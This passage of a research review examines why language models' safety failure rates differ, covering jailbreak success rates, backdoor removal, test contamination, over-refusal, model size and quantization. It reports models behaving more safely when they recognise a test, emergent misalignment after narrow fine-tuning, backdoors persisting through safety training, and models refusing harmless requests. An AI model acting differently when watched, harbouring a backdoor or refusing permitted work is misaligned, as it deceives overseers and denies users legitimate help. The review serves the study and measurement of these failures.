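Qwen and Llama complied with harmful prompts at rates too similar for the test to distinguish, but Llama refused harmless prompts about 14 times as often as Qwen. Airavata refused harmless prompts more often than any other model and still complied with many harmful ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety.

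Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that knowing one rate does not help predict the other. That holds for someone choosing between finished models, but a developer who makes a particular model more cautious may still face a trade-off. Developers differ in skill as well as caution, and differences in skill could hide the trade-off in a comparison across models.

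### Models that have seen the test

A model may do well on a public test because its training data included the prompts. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found base models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from memory. Giving no credit for those questions changed the models' ranking. These base models had memorized the questions before any post-training, so even an experiment that post-trains copies of one base model may start from a contaminated one.

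Evidence of contamination in safety tests comes mainly from classifiers that detect dangerous prompts or responses. In *GuardNet* (2026), one classifier scored a perfect 1.000 on a public test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on prompts new to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts, which it describes as a possible sign of contamination. Scores could also fall because the new prompts are harder or of a different kind. The ten classifiers included Qwen3Guard, the family the Huawei researchers used as their judge, so contamination could affect the judge as well as the models being tested.

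If a developer trains a model to refuse the prompts in a public test, its failure rate on that test will fall even if the model hasn't learned to refuse anything else. Testers usually address this with a private test set, written after the models' release and kept off the internet. Outsiders then can't check whether the prompts are suitable, which is already a problem with Failure-First's data. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the prompts or by reporting results on public and private prompts side by side.

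### Models that can tell they are being tested

A private test set doesn't help if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better because of it. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added a note to prompts saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Four open-weight models then refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often on average across six languages, and 10.6 points more often in English alone. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points, so the models didn't just become more cautious about everything.

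Such notes may work simply because they make the situation sound serious, rather than because they make the model aware of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried several notes on 35 open-weight models. Telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered harmful compliance by 4.8 points on average, while telling it that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8.

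The shifts were far from equal across models, so they changed the differences between the models' rates. One of these two notes lowered a single model's rate by 44.3 points, though most of the effects on individual models weren't statistically significant.

Test awareness especially complicates the claim about alignment training, because post-training seems to make models better at recognizing tests. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within a family, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the base model, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.07. Post-training could therefore make a model somewhat safer and also better at recognizing tests, and the measured improvement in safety would then exceed the real one.

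It is less clear how often models change their behavior when they suspect a test without being given a hint. *SayDo (2026)*, a test of models that control robots, searched the models' written reasoning for such suspicions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. However, the more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution, and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. To check whether suspicion affects a comparison, a tester can make the prompts resemble real use, run them with and without a note about testing, and see whether the gap between the models' failure rates changes.

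### Comparing a model with a modified copy of itself

Many of these problems become smaller when a tester compares a model with a modified copy, such as a quantized version or one with different alignment training. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both versions, its false alarms cancel in the difference between them:

measured difference = (*c* − *f*) × true difference

In the example with true rates of 2% and 6%, the measured difference is 3.4 points instead of 4, but the measured ratio is 1.5 instead of 3. A tester therefore needs to correct for the judge's errors before saying that a change tripled the failure rate.

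Some problems remain because the modification itself can cause them:

| Problem | Does it cancel between a model and its modified copy? |
|---|---|
| Judge error | Partly, as long as the modification doesn't change the style of the responses |
| Number of tries, settings and place of the attack | Yes, if the tester keeps them the same, but the result may not hold under other conditions |
| Incapacity | Only if both versions are equally capable, which heavy quantization could prevent |
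| Over-refusal | No, because new alignment training can change how often the model refuses harmless requests |
| Test prompts in the training data | Yes for prompts in the shared pretraining, but no for prompts in the new training data |
| Test awareness | Not reliably, because post-training can change how well a model recognizes tests |

*When No Benchmark Exists* made this kind of comparison between three Qwen3.5 models and copies of the same size whose refusals had been removed. With reasonably capable judges, the scores separated the originals from the copies almost perfectly. The judges disagreed mainly about how high the scores should be overall, which matters less when measuring the difference between two versions. But those differences changed when a different "auditor", the model that played the user and wrote the questions, was used. The tester therefore has to use the same auditor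 for both versions, and ideally repeat the comparison with another.

Random variation between runs doesn't cancel out either when two models are compared. On the test's 100-point scale, an original model's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points. Averaging nine runs reduced the gap to 0.9 points. If a tester runs the original and the copy only once each, a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

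## Do larger models fail less often?

Larger models fail less often in some comparisons, and size seems to help most when all the models have had the same safety training. But some kinds of failure are more common in larger models.

An early experiment varied both factors. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI company Anthropic tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

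- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version with rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one that scores best
- a version with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

Testers then tried to get harmful output from the models in 38,961 recorded attacks. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the other three versions. The benefit of RLHF over the plain model therefore grew with size. FAR AI later observed the same kind of interaction in its spam experiments.

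Two years later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 automated attack methods. According to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, it found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and argued that training data and procedure matter more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic could give all its models the same training, while *HarmBench* compared models that other developers had already trained.

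### Jailbreaks within one family

More recent tests of jailbreaks point in several directions. The steepest improvement with size is in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first as plain text and then inside published jailbreak templates. These are the attack success rates for two families:

| | Where it ran | Plain requests | In templates | In templates, minus incoherent replies |
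|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Locally, 4-bit | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Locally, 4-bit | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hosting company | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Locally, 4-bit | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Locally, 4-bit | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hosting company | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

The last column assumes that the judge wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success for the attacker. Under this deliberately harsh assumption, the large models still do much better, but the difference between the small models almost disappears. Qwen2.5 7B has 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model and fails only 0.8 points less often. Nearly all of the remaining improvement is between the models that ran locally and those that ran at a hosting company, so differences in how the models were run could explain it as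 well as size could.

The templates raised the failure rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by 11 for the largest. Most of this difference comes from small models' higher starting rates rather than greater sensitivity to jailbreaks. A fairer measure is the odds of failure (failures divided by safe responses). The templates multiplied the odds by 18 for the smallest Qwen model, 11 for the 7B model and 8 for the largest. Across all 12 models, the factor ranged from about 6 to 18. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of safe responses and caught 90% of unsafe ones, small and large models would have nearly the same average factor.

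Size also predicted failure rates poorly across families. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, failed on 25.4% of the template prompts, less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral, with 47 billion, failed on 41.0%. But Phi's lead shrinks considerably if the incoherent replies don't count.

Under other attacks, larger models fail more often, or there is no trend with size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, in which an attack that searches for a harmful suffix succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. Failures also rose with size in most families in the Huawei survey of 32 models. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models were in the middle of their series: the 14B model in Qwen2.5, the 9B in Qwen3.5 and the 12B in Gemma.

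Failure rates could peak at the middle sizes if the smallest models can't follow a complicated attack and the largest recognize it. The peak could also be noise. If a family has five sizes and size has no effect, one of the three middle sizes will still have the highest failure rate 60% of the time.

### The size curves from aiXamine

An overall safety score can rise with size while resistance to jailbreaks gets worse. Deniz and colleagues found that overall safety scores in three model families rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. But these scores also cover areas such as factual accuracy and secure code, where more capable models would likely do better anyway.

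Their detailed results include separate scores for jailbreaks and for safety alignment, which covers mostly direct harmful prompts. Higher scores are better:

| | Overall | Jailbreak robustness | Safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 54.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.5 | 62.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 99.5 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 53.5 | 93.8 |
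| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 48.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 67.6 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 58.3 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 55.4 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 47.8 | 94.1 |

In both the Gemma and Llama families, the largest model has the best overall score and the worst jailbreak score. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the jailbreak score improves greatly, but the safety-alignment score falls. If we read these scores as failure rates, Qwen's safety-alignment failures rise from about 5% to 14%.

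Deniz and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 97.0 on safety alignment, higher than any larger Llama in the table. For direct requests, this counts against their suggestion that a model may need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviours. A minimum size is more plausible for factual accuracy, where Qwen3.5 scored 32.0 with 0.8 billion parameters and 68.8 with 4 billion.

The Llama results are also the reverse of those in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, where the 1B model was by far the easier to jailbreak. The choice of attacks might explain aiXamine's trend. One of its three jailbreak tests hides the request in a cipher, and a small model may look safe simply because it can't decode it. Running conditions can't explain the trend, since Deniz and colleagues ran all the open-weight models locally with the same settings.

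### Do models in one family share a recipe?

A family's curve measures the effect of size only if the developer trained every model the same way. Deniz and colleagues assume that post-training was the same, but there are reasons to doubt it.

The Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so the 70B model differs from the 1B model in more than size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the jailbreak score rises by 36 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters, while the safety-alignment score drops by 11. Both barely change from 4 to 27 billion. A gradual effect of size would be unlikely to move the two scores sharply in opposite directions at the same point. A difference in post-training, or in a default setting such as whether the model reasons before it answers, could easily do so. The scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

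Pretraining can also differ between sizes. Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the Qwen2.5 models differ in depth, width and pretraining settings. Distilling small models from larger ones in the same family can also distort the curve. A small model that learned to refuse by copying a well-trained large one may be safer than if it had been trained from scratch, which would make the family's curve flatter than the true effect of size. If the distillation passed on the large model's abilities but not its caution, the curve would be too steep.

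Distillation can change safety at a fixed size. Deniz and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B at 96.6 for safety alignment and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 at 73.4. That 23-point drop is much larger than the 3-point range across all the Llama sizes in the table. On jailbreaks, distillation lowered the score by about 12 points, which is less than the range of about 20 points across the Llama sizes. Which factor looks more important therefore depends on the test, even before allowing for the differences between releases.

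The Pythia models come closer to a fair test of size. Their developers trained 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. But the largest is small by current standards, and all of them are base models, so a researcher has to add the safety training.

### Capability and the strength of the attacker

For the most advanced models, whose sizes are secret, researchers often compare safety with capability instead, although it is an imperfect substitute for size.

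The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of general ability, with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. Capability accounted for 9.7% of the variance in robustness. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust.

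AISI attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort companies put into them. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one system, and over seven hours on another system released six months later. Meanwhile, companies had added new safety training and separate programs that monitor conversations, and had begun fixing known jailbreaks faster. Because they made these changes over the same period, the roughly fortyfold increase in attack time can't all be credited to alignment training.

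Davies says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's size can't explain this difference, which Davies attributes to the companies' focus on a narrow set of dangerous requests, although the defences include external classifiers as well as training.

Capability matters much more in Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They used language models as attackers, after removing the attackers' own refusals, and tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. In each pair, the attacker had up to 25 tries at each harmful request. They measured the capability gap with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

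gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Here *a* and *t* are the shares of questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. For example, an attacker that scores 62% has a gap of about +0.9 against a target that scores 40%, and −0.9 against one that scores 80%. Attacks usually succeeded when the attacker was more capable than the target, and their success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable.

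If the same attacker tests every model, larger and more capable models will therefore tend to look safer. That advantage may disappear as attackers get better models. This could also partly explain AISI's weak correlation, because its data came from skilled people attacking advanced models, while many of the attackers in the other study were small models. The models AISI tested probably also covered a narrower range of capability, which would tend to lower R².

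A target model's capability predicted the highest attack success rate against it well, with an R² of 0.80. But Panfilov and colleagues left out the early Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than their capability predicted, a result they attribute to heavy safety tuning. Alignment training seems to have mattered most in those models, so excluding them exaggerates how well capability predicts safety among models in general. They also used each developer's finished models, because giving every target the same safety training would have cost too much.

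### How much correction larger models need

Instead of comparing finished models, Canale asks how much training a model needs before it is safe enough. The "alignment burden" is the amount of some resource, such as computation, that a given training method needs to bring the failure rate down to a fixed target. Canale proposes that it follows a power law:

*B*(*N*) = *aN*<sup>α</sup>

*N* is the model's size, *a* is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the burden grows. The important question is whether it grows faster than the budget. Suppose the budget is proportional to size, and a developer makes a model ten times larger:

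| Exponent | Change in burden | Change in the share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by about two-thirds |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

An exponent below 1 means that alignment takes relatively fewer resources as models grow, and one above 1 means that it takes relatively more. The exponent can differ by risk and training method.

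Canale preregistered a pilot study and ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The first three tests used seven base models, and every size got the same corrective training. The models chose between two answers, such as a true one and a false one, or one that expressed a wish for power and one that didn't. In the fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) in five instruction-tuned models and tried to remove it.

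Canale counted the training examples needed to reach a target and converted them to computation. The model also had to keep its score on a general knowledge test within 2 points of where it started. The ranges in brackets allow for the fact that the study estimated several exponents at once:

| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rises from 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
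| False answers | Falls from 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Risky statements about power, survival and similar goals | Between 37% and 48%, with no trend | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Backdoor, trigger known | – | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | – | 10% | Not measurable |

The rates before correction are some of the most direct evidence on whether larger models fail less often, because Alibaba had not yet done any post-training on these models. Greater size made one failure less common, made another more common and left the third about the same, so size had no single effect on safety.

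For false answers and risky statements, the exponents are clearly below 1. A larger model needs fewer examples, although each one takes more computation. For risky statements, a model ten times larger needs about 30% as many examples. A developer who used the same examples at every size would therefore tend to get a safer large model, which fits the result for RLHF in Anthropic's experiment. For agreement with the user, the exponent could be above or below 1.

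Knowing the trigger mattered much more than model size for removing the backdoor. Training that included the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at every size. When the trigger was unknown, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

Canale repeated the first two successful measurements on Qwen3 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both exponents were again below 1: −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky statements. The exponent for risky statements depended heavily on the smallest model, which lost general ability during the correction and never reached the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, and its range included 1.

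The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest Qwen2.5 model started at 12% and had to reach only 10%. When Canale instead measured how much training would halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57 (range 0.10 to 1.00), up from a comparably measured 0.09. The exponents for both false answers and risky statements were also higher among the larger models, so the advantage of size may shrink among the largest ones. Canale shows that exponents would rise this way if a burden is a sum of several power laws, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. A line fitted to small models would then underestimate the burden for large ones.

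The study also provides little evidence about refusals. Canale tried a test with jailbreak templates during development but dropped it before registering the plan, and the study didn't test whether the corrected models refused harmless requests. The models picked between two answers instead of writing their own, so part of the correction may have been the models learning the format.

The closest evidence on attacks is Canale's reanalysis of public data on Pythia models that sort text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The computation needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. As a share of pretraining computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. However, the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated the computation they needed, and spam filters are very different from chatbots.

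### Large models and narrow fine-tuning

Larger models may be more easily harmed by some kinds of further training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of code, using insecure code for one copy of each model and secure code for another. The difference between the copies measures the effect of the insecure content.

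The models then completed 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. One was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

The damage increased with model size (correlation 0.67, p = 0.012). When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation was 0.90. Most of the relationship for code came from models with about 200 billion parameters or more. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs.

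This is limited evidence for a general law, because only four of the 13 models have at least 200 billion parameters. Two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were less affected, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The finding has little direct relevance to someone comparing two 8B models, because none of the small models was consistently affected.

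Misalignment also depended on how the models were fine-tuned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o. Whoever trains a large model can therefore partly control its vulnerability.

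Canale's survey of earlier research lists other ways in which larger models can be less safe. They were more susceptible to poisoned training data, and their backdoors were the most persistent under safety training. They also needed fewer examples to succumb to a "many-shot jailbreak", which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

### How often models fail and how much harm they can do

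A larger model can fail less often and still be more dangerous, because its harmful answers are more likely to work. Suppose a small model complies with 30% of requests for help with a cyberattack, but only 2% of its answers are good enough to use. Out of 1,000 requests, it gives 6 usable answers. If a larger model complies with 10% of requests and 40% of its answers are usable, it gives 40 usable answers, nearly seven times as many, even though it fails a third as often.

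In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. They measured dangerous biological, chemical and cyber skills in models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the models' safeguards. The difference, which they call the safety gap, grew with model size.

For such models, the failure rate with safeguards intact is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could obtain. A regulator concerned about that risk would have reason to consider model size even if alignment training explained nearly all the differences in failure rates between the unmodified models.

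## Does quantization make a model less safe?

Rounding a model to 4 bits often changes its refusal rate by only a few percentage points, but some 4-bit methods have made some models much less safe. Coarser rounding can remove most refusals. The result depends heavily on the model, the rounding method and the software, so "4-bit" alone doesn't adequately describe how a model was rounded.

Quantization is the easiest of the three explanations to test because a researcher only has to compare a trained model with its compressed copy. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this an unusually clean experiment, since compression doesn't change the training data, training objective or prompt. The comparison can still mislead if the researcher runs the two copies in different software.

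### How each method chooses its rounding

The usual 4-bit formats in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, round the weights block by block. This requires no sample text, although llama.cpp can use some to decide which weights need more accuracy.

GPTQ and AWQ always need sample text, known as calibration data. Both methods run it through the original model and record the numbers that reach each layer. GPTQ then tries to preserve each layer's output on that text, rather than the weights themselves. If *W* is the layer's weights, *X* the recorded inputs and *Ŵ* the rounded weights, GPTQ looks for the *Ŵ* that minimizes

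‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. Suppose a layer has only two weights, 0.57 and 0.26, and the allowed levels are 0.1 apart. Ordinary rounding gives 0.6 and 0.3. If the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, GPTQ can stay closer to the layer's original output. After rounding the first weight up by 0.03, it lowers the second by the same amount, to 0.23, which then rounds to 0.2.

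| Inputs | Exact output | Ordinary rounding | Rounding with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (like the calibration text) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 and −1 (unlike it) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Compensation more than halves the error on the familiar inputs, but makes it nine times as large on the unfamiliar ones.

AWQ protects the weights that matter most on the calibration text, the ones that multiply large inputs. It scales these weights up before rounding and reverses the scaling when the model runs. A weight of 0.26 would normally round to 0.3, an error of 0.04. If AWQ first doubles it to 0.52, it rounds to 0.5, and halving that gives 0.25, an error of 0.01. Weights whose inputs are small in the calibration text don't get this protection.

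Neither method checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Ferrara notes that developers choose calibration data to preserve capability, so the data carries no information about bias. The same concern applies to refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) treats the choice of data as itself a safety risk, and tests quantization with both benign and directly harmful data.

Developers could also build safety into the quantization method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) scores each weight by how much small changes to it affect the model's performance on fairness and safety data. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. A seller could reasonably label both this model and one quantized without regard to safety "4-bit".

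### Two studies that seem to disagree

Prasad and Pal tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ, and at 4 bits with AWQ. They collected about 322,000 responses, or roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and sampling setting, and had six judge models label them. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

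Kadadekar's results sound much more alarming. In llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 percentage points when scored by a judge model. With GPTQ, one model's rate fell by 68 points, but this was scored by a program that searches for about 15 typical refusal phrases and misses wordings such as "I can't". By the judge model's labels, the rate fell by 44 points.

When the judge scores everything, the largest change is still much smaller for Q4_K_M (2.7 points) than for AWQ (57) or GPTQ (51). A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of the responses it checked, and its labels didn't change any of the ten cases that Kadadekar considered most dangerous.

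Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes the same 51 combinations of model and format in more detail. These are the refusal rates according to the judge for the four smallest models:

| | 16 bits | Q4_K_M | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 70.0% | 72.7% | – | 41.9% |
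| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Phi-2 changed the most under Q4_K_M, and it improved slightly. Under GPTQ, the failure rate of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0% to 44%. That increase is as large as many of the differences between models from different developers.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different quantization settings. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so they never tried the GPTQ setting behind many of Kadadekar's worst results. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested AWQ at 4 bits. Prasad and Pal found it mostly harmless, while all five of Kadadekar's AWQ copies refused less often than the original models.

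The choice of models may also matter. Kadadekar's two 7-billion-parameter models lost 12 to 19 points under AWQ and GPTQ when scored by the phrase list, while the four smaller ones lost 21 to 68. Prasad and Pal's one clear failure was also a small model. The baselines also differed. Kadadekar compared the quantized 7B models with 8-bit versions instead of the 16-bit originals, which would hide any loss that had already occurred at 8 bits.

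### A change of software

Software may explain much of the largest safety loss Kadadekar found, because the format and the software changed together. The GGUF files, including the 16-bit baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) indicates how much that could matter. It compared Ollama with two other programs for serving models, vLLM and TGI, using Llama 3.2 1B and two other models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rates by the phrase list were:

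| | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 bits, in Ollama | 88–95% | 92.5–98.3% |
| 16 bits, in vLLM and TGI | 54% | 50% |

The compressed copies refused far more often than the original, whereas damage from rounding would make them refuse less often. Banterhearts suspects that the programs apply different chat templates, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

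If Transformers behaves like vLLM and TGI, the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B would refuse only about 52% of Kadadekar's harmful prompts in Transformers, compared with 93.6% in Ollama. Rounding would then account for a drop from 52% to 32% with AWQ or 25% with GPTQ, which is still serious but less than half the published drop.

The model's better writing is another hint that something besides the rounding changed. After conversion to AWQ or GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B scored more than 8 points higher on one measure of text quality. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the model writing full harmful answers instead of short refusals. But Kadadekar measured quality on separate tasks, such as summarization and creative writing, where the model had little reason to refuse. A different chat template could explain both the better writing and some of the lost refusals.

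Software is a less likely explanation for the other models. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, changing the software lowered an overall safety score by only 3 to 7 points, while AWQ and GPTQ quantization lowered refusal rates by 21 to 48 points. However, the safety score also covers bias and truthfulness. To separate the effects of software and quantization, a researcher would need to test the 16-bit originals in the same software as the quantized copies.

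### The same number of bits with different results

In Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, the safety of Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits depended on the rounding method. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found much larger differences in safety when they compressed the KV cache, another part of the model's memory.

While a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations, this key-value cache takes up most of the memory. Xu and colleagues tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, rounding only the cache and leaving the weights at 16 bits. They mainly measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

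Quantizing Qwen2.5 7B to 8 bits affected its refusals on AdvBench very differently depending on the 8-bit format. A format with evenly spaced levels turned 0.2% of refusals into compliance. Two floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, turned 7.1% and 30.3% of refusals into compliance. The format with the 30.3% share keeps fewer bits for precision than the other floating-point format.

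The way a method groups numbers before rounding can matter even more. The simplest method in the study uses one scale for all the numbers in a token's keys and another for its values. Suppose one number is 29 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. With 4 bits, the 16 levels have to cover a range of 30, so they are 2 apart, and nearly all the detail in the smaller numbers disappears. A method called KIVI gives each position in the keys its own scale, so one large number no longer ruins the others. These are the refusal rates on AdvBench:

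| | 16 bits | 2 bits, one scale per token | 2 bits, KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | 8.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 40.6% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 17.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 20.2% | 37.7% |

At 2 bits, replacing the simple method with another restored almost all the refusals that Gemma had lost. Averages over the whole model can also be misleading. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded the cache in every layer, but only 1.9% when they kept the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits.

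A model's precision label may not describe its bits correctly. In the cases Ferrara examined, the actual compression was 3 to 14 times what the nominal label indicated. To make a comparison repeatable, researchers have to report the rounding method, its settings and calibration data, which parts of the model they compressed, and the software that ran the compressed model.

### Averages that hide changed answers

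A model's refusal rate can barely change even when many of its individual answers do. Mistral 7B refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench prompts with a 16-bit cache and 330 with a 3-bit cache. But figures from Xu and colleagues imply that, with the 3-bit cache, the model complied with about 56 prompts it had refused before and refused about 58 it had complied with.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that this model lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, but it also gained nearly as many, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. The overall rate is the relevant figure for judging whether alignment training explains safety differences better than quantization does. The individual changes still matter to a company that has checked that the original model refuses certain dangerous requests and assumes a quantized copy will too.

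A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of HarmBench prompts, up from 65.3%, but it also refused 30.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5 9B largely stopped distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones. It refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts and complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had originally refused.

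Some answers change without any quantization, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size can slightly alter the calculations. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* re-examined 55 cases in which the label seemed to flip between refusal and compliance. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the flips, and a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch removed them all. Testers should therefore also run the uncompressed model under different batch conditions to learn how many flips occur without quantization.

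Tests of refusal can also miss other kinds of harm. Ferrara varied the precision of several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that they kept refusing harmful requests. But 24% to 27% of the compressed models' answers to open-ended questions contained unprompted stereotypes, according to a judge model. That rate barely changed with the level of compression, and Ferrara doesn't claim that more compression reliably increases bias. The result is better evidence that standard safety tests miss stereotypes than that quantization causes them.

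### Sampling temperature

Another setting that developers change to suit their product is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a score, and at temperature *T* the probability of choosing a word is proportional to

*e*<sup>score / *T*</sup>

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick one of the other words.

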